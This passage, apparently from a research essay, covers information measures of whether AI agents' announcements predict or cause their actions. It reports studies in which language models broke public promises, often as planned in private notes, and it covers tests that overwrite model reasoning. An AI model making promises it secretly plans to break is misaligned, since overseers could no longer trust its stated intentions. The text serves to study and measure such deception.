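She loses an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per round with Agent 1, which keeps its word in 90% of rounds. She loses 3.005 bits per round with Agent 2, which does the opposite of what it says in 90% of rounds. That is about three times the 1 bit per round she would lose if she ignored Agent 2's statements and gave each action a probability of one half.

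The loss has two sources. Write p(a|s) for how often the agent actually takes action a after statement s. The observer's surprise then splits into two parts:

log₂(1/q) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q)

The average of log₂(1/p) over all rounds is the conditional entropy H(A|S). The average of log₂(p/q) after a given statement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how many extra bits of surprise someone suffers by expecting the proportions q when the true proportions are p:

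D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log₂[ p(a) / q(a) ]

It is 0 when the expectation is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is infinite if something happens that the observer had considered impossible. Averaging it over the statements gives the full decomposition:

L = H(A|S) + Σ p(s) · D(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))

H(A|S) measures how unpredictable the agent's actions remain after a statement, even to an observer who knows its habits perfectly. The divergence measures systematic misstatement, the gap between what the agent does after a statement and what the observer expected from it. The observer can remove the divergence by learning the agent's habits.

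For Agent 2, the divergence is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.536 bits after either statement. Adding the agent's conditional entropy of 0.469 bits gives the loss of 3.005 bits. Agent 1's divergence is 0 because it is exactly as reliable as the observer expects.

### Resolution and reliability

People who score probability forecasts, such as weather forecasts, use the same decomposition. They start from the uncertainty of the outcome, subtract the "resolution" (how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcomes) and add the "reliability" term (how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies). Despite its name, a high reliability term is bad. With the logarithmic loss used here, the uncertainty is H(A), the resolution is I(S;A) and the reliability term is the average divergence:

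L = H(A) − I(S;A) + average divergence

A forecaster has good resolution but terrible reliability if it rains on 10% of the days given a 90% chance of rain and on 90% of the days given a 10% chance. Anyone who knows this pattern can reverse the forecasts. Mutual information measures only resolution, so it scores Agent 2 as high as Agent 1.

| Agent | Uncertainty | Resolution | Average divergence | Literal-reading loss |
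| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 (keeps its word 90% of the time) | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Agent 2 (does the opposite 90% of the time) | 1 | 0.531 | 2.536 | 3.005 |
| Agent 3 (always says "share", shares 90% of the time) | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 1 | 3.322 | 3.322 |
| Keeps its word on a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.737 |

All values are in bits per round, with 90% trust. The loss can't replace mutual information, because it is equally low for Agents 1 and 3, although only Agent 1's statements help predict its actions. The last two rows show that someone who knows the record would much rather deal with the agent that always does the opposite of what it says, while someone who takes statements literally would lose about half as much with the coin-tosser as with that agent.

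If an observer trusts all statements equally, the total loss is also just the match rate on another scale. For two actions and 90% trust, it equals 3.322 − 3.170 × the match rate. The decomposition adds information because it shows how much of the loss the observer could avoid by learning the agent's habits.

The divergence can also show which statements are misleading. Agent 4 shares in 90% of rounds after saying "share" but also in 60% after saying "keep". Its divergence is 0 after "share" and 1.083 bits after "keep", so an overseer needs to reinterpret only "keep".

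### Who sets the meaning and the trust

In the share-or-keep game, the statements name the options, so they need no interpretation. But when a software agent writes "I'll clean up the old files", one engineer may expect it to delete them and another may expect it to archive them. If an analyst codes the statement as "archive" and the agent deletes the files, the divergence rises whether the agent lied or the analyst misunderstood the statement.

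The people who will rely on a statement, or coders with a similar background, should decide what it means before anyone sees the agent's actions. If a developer could define the terms afterwards, they could declare that Agent 2's "share" means "keep", and Agent 2 would then count as honest, like Agent 1.

The degree of trust needs the same protection. Its effect on the loss, in bits per round, is large:

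| Trust in the stated action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 0.574 | 1.842 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 3.005 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 5.981 |

At 50% trust, the observer ignores the statements, and her loss is the same for both agents. At 100%, a single broken statement would make the loss infinite. The trust that minimises the loss is the agent's match rate, which is 90% for Agent 1 and 10% for Agent 2. Trusting Agent 2 at 10% amounts to taking every statement to mean its opposite, and it lowers the loss to 0.469 bits. An analyst who fits the trust to the data would therefore give the liar a good score again.

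For this reason the analyst should choose the trust in advance and keep it above the level of chance (50% for two actions, 12.5% for eight). If two agents choose from the same number of actions, the same one has the lower loss at every level of trust above chance. The size of the gap does vary with the level, so it is sensible to report the loss at two or three levels. The match rate of comparable agents is a natural choice, because it is roughly what an observer without a record of this agent could justify. The divergence then also includes the observer's error about how reliable the agent is. At 90% trust, she loses 0.152 bits per round even with a perfectly honest agent, because she trusts it too little.

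### Language models that choose their own promises

In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the researchers assigned the announcements. The companion paper *When Agents Lie*, by Jerick Shi and four co-authors, let language models write their own. Five agents play together, and each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
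2. The agents announce their intentions publicly in a fixed order, so that later speakers see the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its final action.

The agents then see everyone's actions and payoffs and rate their trust in one another from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the next round's planning prompt. The announcements are cheap talk, and each agent is prompted to maximise its own outcome.

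The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They played six games in 126 conditions, of which 18 used groups of a single model and 108 mixed two models. Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds, for about 126,000 agent-rounds in total.

The table shows how often agents in single-model groups broke their announcements. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were already in the agent's private plan, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the rounds.

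| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 97% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home, with a good time only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 99% (100%) | 37% (74%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 10% (28%) | 54% (89%) |
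| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not, with a loss for all if nobody does | 29% (4.5%) | 66% (87%) | 62% (44%) |
| Public Goods | Pay 0–5 tokens into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 88% (95%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5, with rewards set by the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 25% (75%) | 0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude never broke an announcement in the Weakest Link game but broke its announcement in 62% of cases in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Llama has the widest range of any single model, from about 10% to 98.6%.

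Agents had already planned most of the breaks in private. The share is above 90% where breaking was most common and about 79% across all single-model groups. The paper lists GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, at 4.5%, but three other combinations are also below half: GPT-5.2 in El Farol, Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Whether an agent's private plan or its public announcement better predicts its action can depend on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's final action matched its plan in over 99% of cases and its announcement in only 3%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its action matched its announcement in 71% of cases and its plan in only 54%, so an overseer who treated the plan as the real intention would have predicted its action less accurately than one who relied on the announcement.

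*When Agents Lie* calls the measure "self-reported" premeditation because the model also generates the private plans as text, and they may not reflect the computation behind its choice. The prompts are another reason for caution, since they request the intended action and the planned announcement separately, which hints to the agent that the two might differ. They also show each agent its own plan again before it announces and before it acts, which could make it more likely to follow the plan.

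### When listeners take announcements literally

The mixed groups suggest that an agent can earn less by believing announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62. When it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcements, it earned even less, 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. *When Agents Lie* attributes this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

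The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The paper also counts how often an agent's action agrees with what another agent announced. Llama's actions agreed with GPT-5.2's announcements more often than the reverse (52% against 43% when Llama spoke first), as the explanation implies. Among Claude agents the opposite held, with Llama's actions agreeing with Claude's announcements 55% of the time and Claude's actions agreeing with Llama's announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the others. A lone Llama agent did badly in these groups, but its trust in announcements may not be the whole reason.

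### Honest announcements of the same choice

The pairing of Claude and GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma shows the difference between U and the literal-reading loss most clearly. An expensive dish is worth 5 more to a diner than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, which the five diners split equally. Ordering EXPENSIVE earns a diner 3.80 more, whatever the others order. But if all five order EXPENSIVE they earn 2 each, and if all five order CHEAP they earn 3 each. A promise to order CHEAP fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, because every diner would like the others to believe it and none has an incentive to keep it.

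According to *When Agents Lie*, both models ordered EXPENSIVE in every round. In the first round (Round 0), they mostly announced CHEAP, so about 90% of their announcements were false. By Round 3, both announced EXPENSIVE, and none of their announcements were false.

| | Round 0 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | EXPENSIVE | EXPENSIVE |
| False announcements | about 90% | 0% |
| Payoff per agent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
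| H(A) and I(S;A) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| U | undefined | undefined |
| Literal-reading loss at 90% trust | about 3 bits | 0.15 bits |

The information measures in this table are not in the paper but come from applying the formulas above to its reported rates. Because the action never varies, U does not reflect the change from false to true announcements. The literal-reading loss falls by about 95%, and in both rounds all of the loss is divergence, since H(A|S) is 0. Agent 2 has the same loss of about 3 bits, but 0.469 of those bits are unpredictability. An observer who knew that Claude and GPT-5.2 always order EXPENSIVE would have zero loss.

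The agents' trust ratings of one another followed the announcements, rising from an average of about 1.3 to about 4.0, even though everyone kept ordering the dish that left the whole group worse off. Groups of only Claude agents changed in a similar way. The share of their announcements that were false fell from 100% in Round 0 to 6% in Round 1, while their average payoff stayed at about 2.00. In later rounds, between 12% and 28% of their announcements were false.

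The fall to 0% can't have lasted in every version of the mixed pairing either. The paper's appendix gives 12 ten-round averages for Claude and GPT-5.2 in this game, one for each model in each of six arrangements, and the share of false announcements ranges from 9% to 76%. Five of the 12 averages exceed 30%, which would be impossible if every announcement from Round 3 onwards had been true, because only the first three of the ten rounds could then have contained false ones.

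### Why a break rate is not enough

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements almost equally often (96.7% and 98.4%) in single-model groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 announced CHEAP and ordered EXPENSIVE, and its agents earned 2.00 each as a result. Llama announced EXPENSIVE and ordered CHEAP, so its agents behaved better than they had said they would and earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum that a group can share equally.

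In both cases, an informed observer could learn almost nothing from the announcements. GPT-5.2's action never varied, so I(S;A) was 0. Llama's average payoff implies that it ordered CHEAP about 99% of the time, which limits I(S;A) to less than 0.1 bits. But if an agent in a two-action game announced each action half the time and broke its word in 97% of rounds after either announcement, I(S;A) would be 0.806 bits. So at a break rate of about 97%, an agent's statements may remove most of an observer's uncertainty about its actions or none of it.

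Intermediate break rates are no more informative. Suppose a software agent reads, writes, sends and deletes files equally often. It announces reading and writing truthfully but says "send" before it deletes and "delete" before it sends. It breaks its word half the time, yet its U is 1. If another agent took the stated action half the time and otherwise picked one of the other three at random, it would break its word just as often, but its U would be much lower.

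In the Diner's Dilemma, the agents' actions can be inferred from the payoffs. For several of the other games, calculating I(S;A) would require counts of how often each announcement occurred with each action, because the published break rates and average payoffs don't determine it.

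## Whether the statement adds to the context, and whether it causes the action

An observer who knew that GPT-5.2 always orders the expensive dish didn't need its announcements. Overseers are often in a similar position. The engineer supervising the software agent has read the task and may expect it to run the test suite whether or not it says so. I(S;A) measures how much a statement helps predict the action for an observer who knows only the long-run frequencies. It doesn't measure how much the statement helps someone who also knows the situation, or whether the agent would have acted differently if it had said something else.

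### Conditional mutual information

The conditional mutual information I(S;A|X) measures what the statement tells an observer who already knows the context, X. She sorts the episodes by context, works out the mutual information within each group, and averages the results, weighting each context by how often it occurs:

I(S;A|X) = Σ p(x) · I(S;A|X = x)

This equals H(A|X) − H(A|S,X), the uncertainty that the context leaves minus the uncertainty that the context and the statement leave together.

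Suppose a light turns green or red at random before each round of the share-or-keep game. On green the agent says "share" and shares, and on red it says "keep" and keeps. Someone who can't see the light learns the action from the statement, so I(S;A) is 1 bit, but I(S;A|X) is 0 because anyone who can see the light already knows what the agent will do.

Knowing the context can also make a statement more informative. Suppose the user picks "share" or "keep" at random each round. Before hearing the pick, the agent says, with equal probability, either "I will do whatever the user picks" or "I will do the opposite", and it always does what it said. After either statement the agent shares half the time, so I(S;A) is 0. The pick alone doesn't predict the action either. Together, the pick and the statement determine the action, so I(S;A|X) is 1 bit.

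| | Context alone, I(X;A) | Statement alone, I(S;A) | Statement given the context, I(S;A\|X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The light sets both statement and action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The statement says how to use the pick | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, the first and last columns add up to 1 bit, the total information that the context and the statement together provide about the action. In general, I(X,S;A) = I(X;A) + I(S;A|X).

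The second example depends on the agent using both sentences. If it said "I will do whatever the user picks" in every round, both measures of the statement would be 0, as they are for Agent 3.

Most records fall between these extremes. Suppose the 100 rounds of the original share-or-keep table divide evenly between rounds in which the partner had just shared and rounds in which the partner had just kept:

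| | Partner had shared: agent shared | Partner had shared: agent kept | Partner had kept: agent shared | Partner had kept: agent kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said "share" | 40 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Said "keep" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 33 |

The agent mostly copies its partner. The statements provide 0.034 bits of information about the action in the first group and 0.088 in the second, which average to an I(S;A|X) of 0.061 bits, compared with an I(S;A) of 0.296. Once the partner's last move is known, 0.584 bits of uncertainty about the action remain, and the statement removes about a tenth of that.

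Whether a statement adds information depends on what the analyst includes in the context, X. An observer with a complete copy of a deterministic program could calculate every action in advance, so a statement would add no information about them. X should therefore contain what the person relying on the statement would know, and researchers should list its contents.

People do state intentions that specify an action only in combination with the context. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and "tit-for-tat" means doing whatever the other player did last. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that players who announced tit-for-tat before play followed it in 95.9% of cases. The announcements may still have added little for an observer who could see the game, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation prescribe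 the same move while a partner keeps cooperating. An observer can distinguish the two only in rounds after a defection. Players who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only about half of the cases in which the partner defected.

### Speaker consistency

Natasha Jaques and seven colleagues introduced speaker consistency in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents collected apples and cleaned a river in a simulated world, and could send each other initially meaningless symbols. Jaques and colleagues normalised the score to lie between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues use a simpler version, I(S;A), with the agent's message as S.

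Other researchers have used several versions of "speaker consistency", so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) lists four papers from 2019 and 2020 that report the measure. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides the mutual information by the average of the message and action entropies, which gives the same number as the symmetric uncertainty coefficient in SAS. The formula in the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) relates messages to the agent's whole trajectory instead of its next action.

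*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found higher speaker consistency in teams that had trained against rivals. It took this result, together with a measure of how listeners' actions relate to messages, as a sign that competition makes messages more informative to other agents. The experiment by Lowe and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about using speaker consistency as evidence for that conclusion.

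### Messages that nobody could have used

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play one-round games. Both agents saw the payoffs for both players. One agent sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they had no direct effect on the payoffs. The games had two, four or eight actions, and four, six or ten possible messages.

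When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. If their interests partly overlapped, they settled on a single action, which left no uncertainty for a message to remove. When Lowe and colleagues drew new random payoffs for every round, the messages began to predict the actions. In plots of the two-action game, one agent seemed to be announcing its next move quite clearly.

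They then repeated the training with every message scrambled, meaning that a random message took its place before anyone saw it. Nobody could learn anything from a scrambled message, so there was no benefit in sending an informative one. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training condition | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal messages | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
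| Scrambled messages | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

These values are in bits. The published figures for the two-action game use natural logarithms and are 0.202 for normal messages, 0.198 for scrambled messages and 0.028 for separate networks. Variation between training runs is large enough to explain the differences among the first three rows.

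The messages predicted the actions because of how the networks were designed. Each agent had one network that read the payoffs, and its last layer fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To choose actions well, the network had to arrange that layer so that a simple boundary separated the games calling for one action from those calling for another. The message output also divided the layer with simple boundaries. Even randomly placed boundaries tend to put more of one group on each side, so the messages predicted the actions when the message output had received no training.

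With separate networks for messages and actions, most of the relationship disappeared. About a quarter of it remained in the four-action games, so Lowe and colleagues' statement that it "completely disappears" is too strong for those games. Some relationship is expected even with separate networks, because both still receive the same payoffs as input.

In the published algorithm, each agent sees both messages before it acts, so scrambling the messages appears to have hidden the speaker's message from the speaker as well as the listener. The speaker's action was still correlated with the message it had sent. If the speaker never saw that message again, the message can't have caused the action.

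Lowe and colleagues also asked why the agents didn't use normal messages that did predict actions. They trained further networks, called probes, to predict an opponent's action with and without its message. Leaving the message out did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the probes could already predict the action from the payoffs. This is close to the example of the light, since I(S;A) is well above 0 but the statement adds little for anyone who knows the context. However, accuracy, like lambda, can miss information that changes the probabilities of actions without changing which action is most likely, so the probes don't quite establish that I(S;A|X) was 0.

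The same pattern appeared when the agents could remember the previous five rounds and used a different learning algorithm. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could arise wherever one network produces both messages and actions. Language models fit that description, but unlike those agents, they can usually read what they have just written.

### Whether the listener reacts

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which a message is related to what the speaker sees or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what another agent does. Speaker consistency measures only positive signalling.

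Jaques et al. proposed measuring listening by "instantaneous coordination", the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. This measure can miss listening entirely. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully, and the listener always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to "left" is sometimes left and sometimes right. Over many games, the listener's moves appear unrelated to the messages, so the score is 0 even though the listener uses every message. This is the same problem as in the user's-pick example, and including the payoffs in X solves it.

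*Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) computes the mutual information between the message and the listener's action, given the listener's view of the grid it moves in. Jaques and colleagues also condition on the situation when they measure a message's influence, and they include the listener's internal memory because earlier events stored there could affect its action. They found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so averaging over a whole record can make an occasionally important message look nearly useless.

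Lowe and colleagues propose a measure, the causal influence of communication, that goes beyond conditioning by intervening on the message. In each game, the experimenter substitutes every possible message in turn, records how the listener's action probabilities change, and uses those probabilities to compute the mutual information between message and action. Because the experimenter sets the message, nothing else in the game can be responsible for the relationship.

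If messages have no effect, mutual information is 0, and the algorithm as printed would return 0. Lowe and colleagues instead report minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three game sizes. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. Adding the entropy of messages sent with equal probability to the mutual information would produce exactly these minimums, though the paper doesn't mention this step. Subtracting the minimum from the average of 1.408 in the two-action games leaves 0.022 nats, or about 0.03 bits. In the eight-action games, the difference is zero to three decimal places. The conclusion that listeners mostly ignored the messages still holds.

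### Replacing the agent's own statement

Causal influence of communication measures the effect on the listener's action, but an overseer wants to know about the speaker's action. Even a high I(S;A|X) doesn't show that a statement affects the speaker's action, because something the observer can't see may cause both.

Two agents play the share-or-keep game. A planner privately tosses a coin, announces the result and then acts on the coin. A follower announces "share" or "keep" at random, reads its own announcement and does what it says. Both keep their word in every round, and I(S;A|X) is 1 bit for both, so no one can distinguish them from records of ordinary play alone. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing an announcement of "share" to "keep" before the agent acts, leaving everything else the same. The planner still shares, but the follower keeps the coins.

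A statement can also cause an action even when the mutual information between them, I(S;A), is 0. For example, an agent may say "share" in every round and share only because it has said so. I(S;A) is 0 because neither the statement nor the action varies, but replacing the statement would change the action.

The formula for causal influence carries over, with the agent's own later action in place of the listener's:

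C = Σ p(x) Σ r(s) · D( p(a | do(s), x) ‖ p̄(a | x) )

Here do(s) is Judea Pearl's notation for setting the statement to s from outside, instead of waiting for the agent to say it. The experimenter inserts each statement with frequency r(s), p̄ is the average of the resulting action probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If she inserts "share" and "keep" equally often, C is 1 bit for the follower and 0 for the planner. C is also 1 bit for an agent that does the opposite of the inserted statement, so she should also report how often the action matches the statement.

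This experiment is hardly possible with people, because they remember what they said, but with a language model it can be as simple as editing the transcript the model reads before it acts. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises a version for reasoning, in which the tester overwrites one step with a thought that contradicts it, then runs the agent again from that point so that later steps can change. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a model's whole reasoning block with fixed text and holds the images, instructions and model constant. The replacement comes from the model's own earlier outputs, which is a sensible precaution, since text the model would never write may affect it just by being strange.

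### Tests on language models

Recent experiments have altered reasoning more often than public statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* alters the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, as it moves left, right, up or down through a text maze with a key and a locked door. In 396 trials, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, then made the model choose immediately. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

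The researchers appended a single sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to the suggested move every time when it had assigned less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually have made, and in 62.5% of cases when it had assigned at least 95% to its original move. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

In the same experiments, the researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose, to see when its preference stopped changing. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled before the commitment, with a median lead of 523 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The commitment in the text therefore usually came after the decision, as with the planner, but overwriting the text could still change the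 move, as with the follower. Both can be true because a language model reads its text again as it produces each new token, so a sentence that only reports a decision can still affect what the model does next.

This is limited evidence about stated intentions because the altered text was reasoning, not an announcement to anyone, and because the model had to choose immediately, without a chance to notice a mistake and recover.

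In the games of Shi and colleagues, models departed from their assigned public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, but this figure doesn't measure how much the announcements affected the models' actions. If each situation came with every possible announcement equally often, a model that ignored its announcements would break them half the time in a game with two options and five-sixths of the time in a game with six. It would be better to compare a model's actions in the same situation after different assigned announcements, which Shi and colleagues' exhaustive list of scenarios should make possible.

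*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) comes closest to the test for public statements. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each action. The models changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

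To find out what part of the text was responsible, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions with different text in the place of the current message, keeping the earlier history fixed. For each version they calculated expected switching, the chance that the action probabilities in two consecutive rounds would produce different actions. The table shows the reduction in percentage points compared with no message at all:

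| Text that the model read before acting | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own message | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Its own message, presented as its partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated dummy text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |

In Qwen, Falcon and Granite, unrelated text made the model's actions less variable than its own message did. A researcher who compared only "own message" with "no message" in Qwen would have found a clear effect and might have attributed it to the message's content. Most of the unrelated text's effect in Qwen (6.44 of the 7.39 points) came from making the model more certain of its action within each round. Any text may do this, whether or not it mentions the action, so tests of stated intentions need a placebo of unrelated text.

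Qwen also reacted almost three times as strongly to its own words when they appeared to come from its partner. But expected switching measures steadiness, not whether the action matches the statement, so a model that announces cooperation and defects in every round counts as perfectly steady.

### What the replacement test can establish

If replacing the statement leaves the action unchanged, the original statement did not determine the action in that situation. It may still predict the action very well, as it does for the planner. An unchanged action isn't evidence of dishonesty either.

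If replacing a statement leaves the action unchanged, the agent may still be paying attention to what it has said. Another copy of the plan may remain in the transcript. In *When Agents Lie*, agents saw their private plan again before acting, so a tester who replaced only the announcement would leave the plan in place. The replacement may also be too weak. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning about how to stop an employee called Kyle. After "But I'm not sure", the model kept the same plan, while "However, that's speculative" made it change the plan. A tester who tried only one of these sentences could have concluded that the model ignores such edits or that it responds to them, depending on which sentence they chose. The paper argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, that is, generating many alternative continuations.

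An agent may also read the replacement and reject it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks, and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases. After training to evaluate actions, it did so in 28.25%, and it chose correctly in 50.75% of cases, up from 2.25%. The inserted text had less effect because the trained model often recognised a bad argument, so the smaller effect does not show that the model's own reasoning had become irrelevant to its actions.

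A positive result is also ambiguous, because the model may be treating the inserted statement as an instruction, or it may follow any recent suggestion, whoever made it. I think the most useful experiment would sample the agent's action many times under each of four conditions: its real statement, a statement of a different action that it might plausibly have made, unrelated text of the same length, and no statement. If inserting a statement makes the action it names more likely, and the unrelated text has no such effect, the content of the statement is affecting the action. Presenting the same words as someone else's would then show whether it matters that the agent said them.

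Whether an overseer needs this test depends on how she plans to use the agent's statements. If she reads them only to decide when to step in, prediction is enough as long as conditions stay the same. If she requires the agent to announce a safe plan, hoping this will make it behave safely, the statement has to affect the action. That requirement would not work on the planner, because making it say "share" would not change what it does.

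### Forecasting an action and committing to it

Philosophers draw a related distinction between predicting what one will do and committing to do it. Elizabeth Anscombe begins *Intention* (1957) with two sentences of the same grammatical form. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention.

She later illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match, the mistake may be in what he bought. This difference remains even if the two lists contain the same words.

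A software agent can make both forecasts and commitments. If it says "I will probably run out of time before the last file" and then finishes, its conduct is not at fault, because the statement was only a forecast. "I will leave the customer database alone" is a commitment, so the agent is at fault if it then deletes a table. Mutual information is symmetric, so it measures how strongly statements and actions are related but not which should have been different.

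Paul Grice, in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), argued that people who intend to do something must also think that they will do it. He imagines a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, but adds that he may be in prison by then. The listener feels misled, because the man should have said that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. On this view, every sincere statement of intention includes a forecast, and an observer can fairly score it as one.

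Michael Bratman disagreed in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), arguing that someone can intend to do something without believing he will succeed. For example, he can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may absent-mindedly cycle past it. Bratman distinguished intentions by their role in planning. In his view, someone who intends to do something treats the question of whether to do it as settled, goes on to decide how to do it, and resists reconsidering without a reason.

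Bratman's account seems more useful for interpreting the scores. An agent with a firm intention and poor control over its actions will have a high H(A|S), and a detached agent that predicts its own actions accurately will have a low one. Neither value shows whether the agent is committed to anything. The replacement test doesn't show this either, because the planner may be fully committed to the result of its coin toss even though its announcement has no effect.

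Promises are different because making a promise is supposed to give the agent a reason to keep it. If an agent would have done the same thing without promising, it may have kept its promises only because they happened to match its plans. Such an agent could keep every promise until it has a reason to do something else.

### When an agent drops a plan for good reason

Bratman's intentions resist reconsideration, but they don't rule it out, and a sensible agent abandons a plan when it discovers that the plan would do harm. Suppose a software agent says "I will migrate the database tonight" in 50 of 100 episodes and "I will wait" in the other 50. It then checks the backup, which turns out to have failed in a fifth of the episodes after either statement. Three agents respond differently:

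- The careful agent migrates when it said that it would, unless the backup has failed.
- The stubborn agent always does what it said.
- The fickle agent abandons a fifth of its planned migrations at random, whatever the state of the backup.

| | U | H(A\|S) | H(A\|S,X) | Migrations with a failed backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.628 | 0.361 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
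| Fickle | 0.628 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 8 |

Here X is the state of the backup, and the entropies are in bits. The stubborn agent scores best for predictability and puts the data at risk most often. The careful and fickle agents have identical scores until the analyst takes the state of the backup into account. The uncertainty about the careful agent's actions then disappears, because its departures from the plan follow a rule, but the uncertainty about the fickle agent's actions remains.

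An H(A|S) above 0 is therefore not always a fault in the agent. It still leaves the overseer unsure what will happen that night, because she hears the statement before anyone has checked the backup. The agent could help by taking the advice of Grice's listener and saying "I will migrate unless the backup has failed". This wouldn't tell her whether the backup will fail, so H(A|S) would still be 0.361 bits. But she would know what the outcome depends on, and the agent would have done what it said in all 100 episodes.

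The analyst should also decide before the test which discoveries count as good reasons for dropping a plan. If she waits until afterwards and has enough details of each episode to choose from, she can find some feature that was present almost every time the agent didn't do what it said. Adding that feature to X would make a fickle agent appear to have had good reasons for changing its plans.

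## Measuring statements made in ordinary language from limited data

The share-or-keep agent can make two statements and take two actions, so its whole record fits in four counts. A software agent writes free text and rarely repeats a sentence, and the engineer may have only a hundred test runs to judge it by. Free text and small samples each distort the scores, and the most common errors make statements look more informative than they are.

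A test of such an agent has five steps:

1. Fix the action categories before any episode runs, along with the rule that assigns each logged command to a category.
2. Get the statement before the act, and save it with a time stamp so that nobody later confuses it with a report.
3. Code each statement, or give its text to a predictor, without access to what the agent did next.
4. Estimate H(A), H(A|S) and U, allowing for the number of episodes.
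5. Test whether unrelated statements and actions could have produced a score as high, and give an interval.

In the second step, the analyst can wait for the agent to state an intention or ask for one. Waiting leaves gaps. About a third of Zhang and colleagues' rounds, for example, contained no stated decision. Asking fills the gaps but changes what the agent reads before it acts, and Lorè and colleagues found that even unrelated text can shift a model's behaviour. To check whether asking changed the mix of actions, the analyst can compare against some episodes run without the question.

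### Turning sentences into categories

Suppose an agent makes three kinds of statement in the share-or-keep game.

| Statement | Rounds | Rounds in which it shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I will share" | 40 | 38 |
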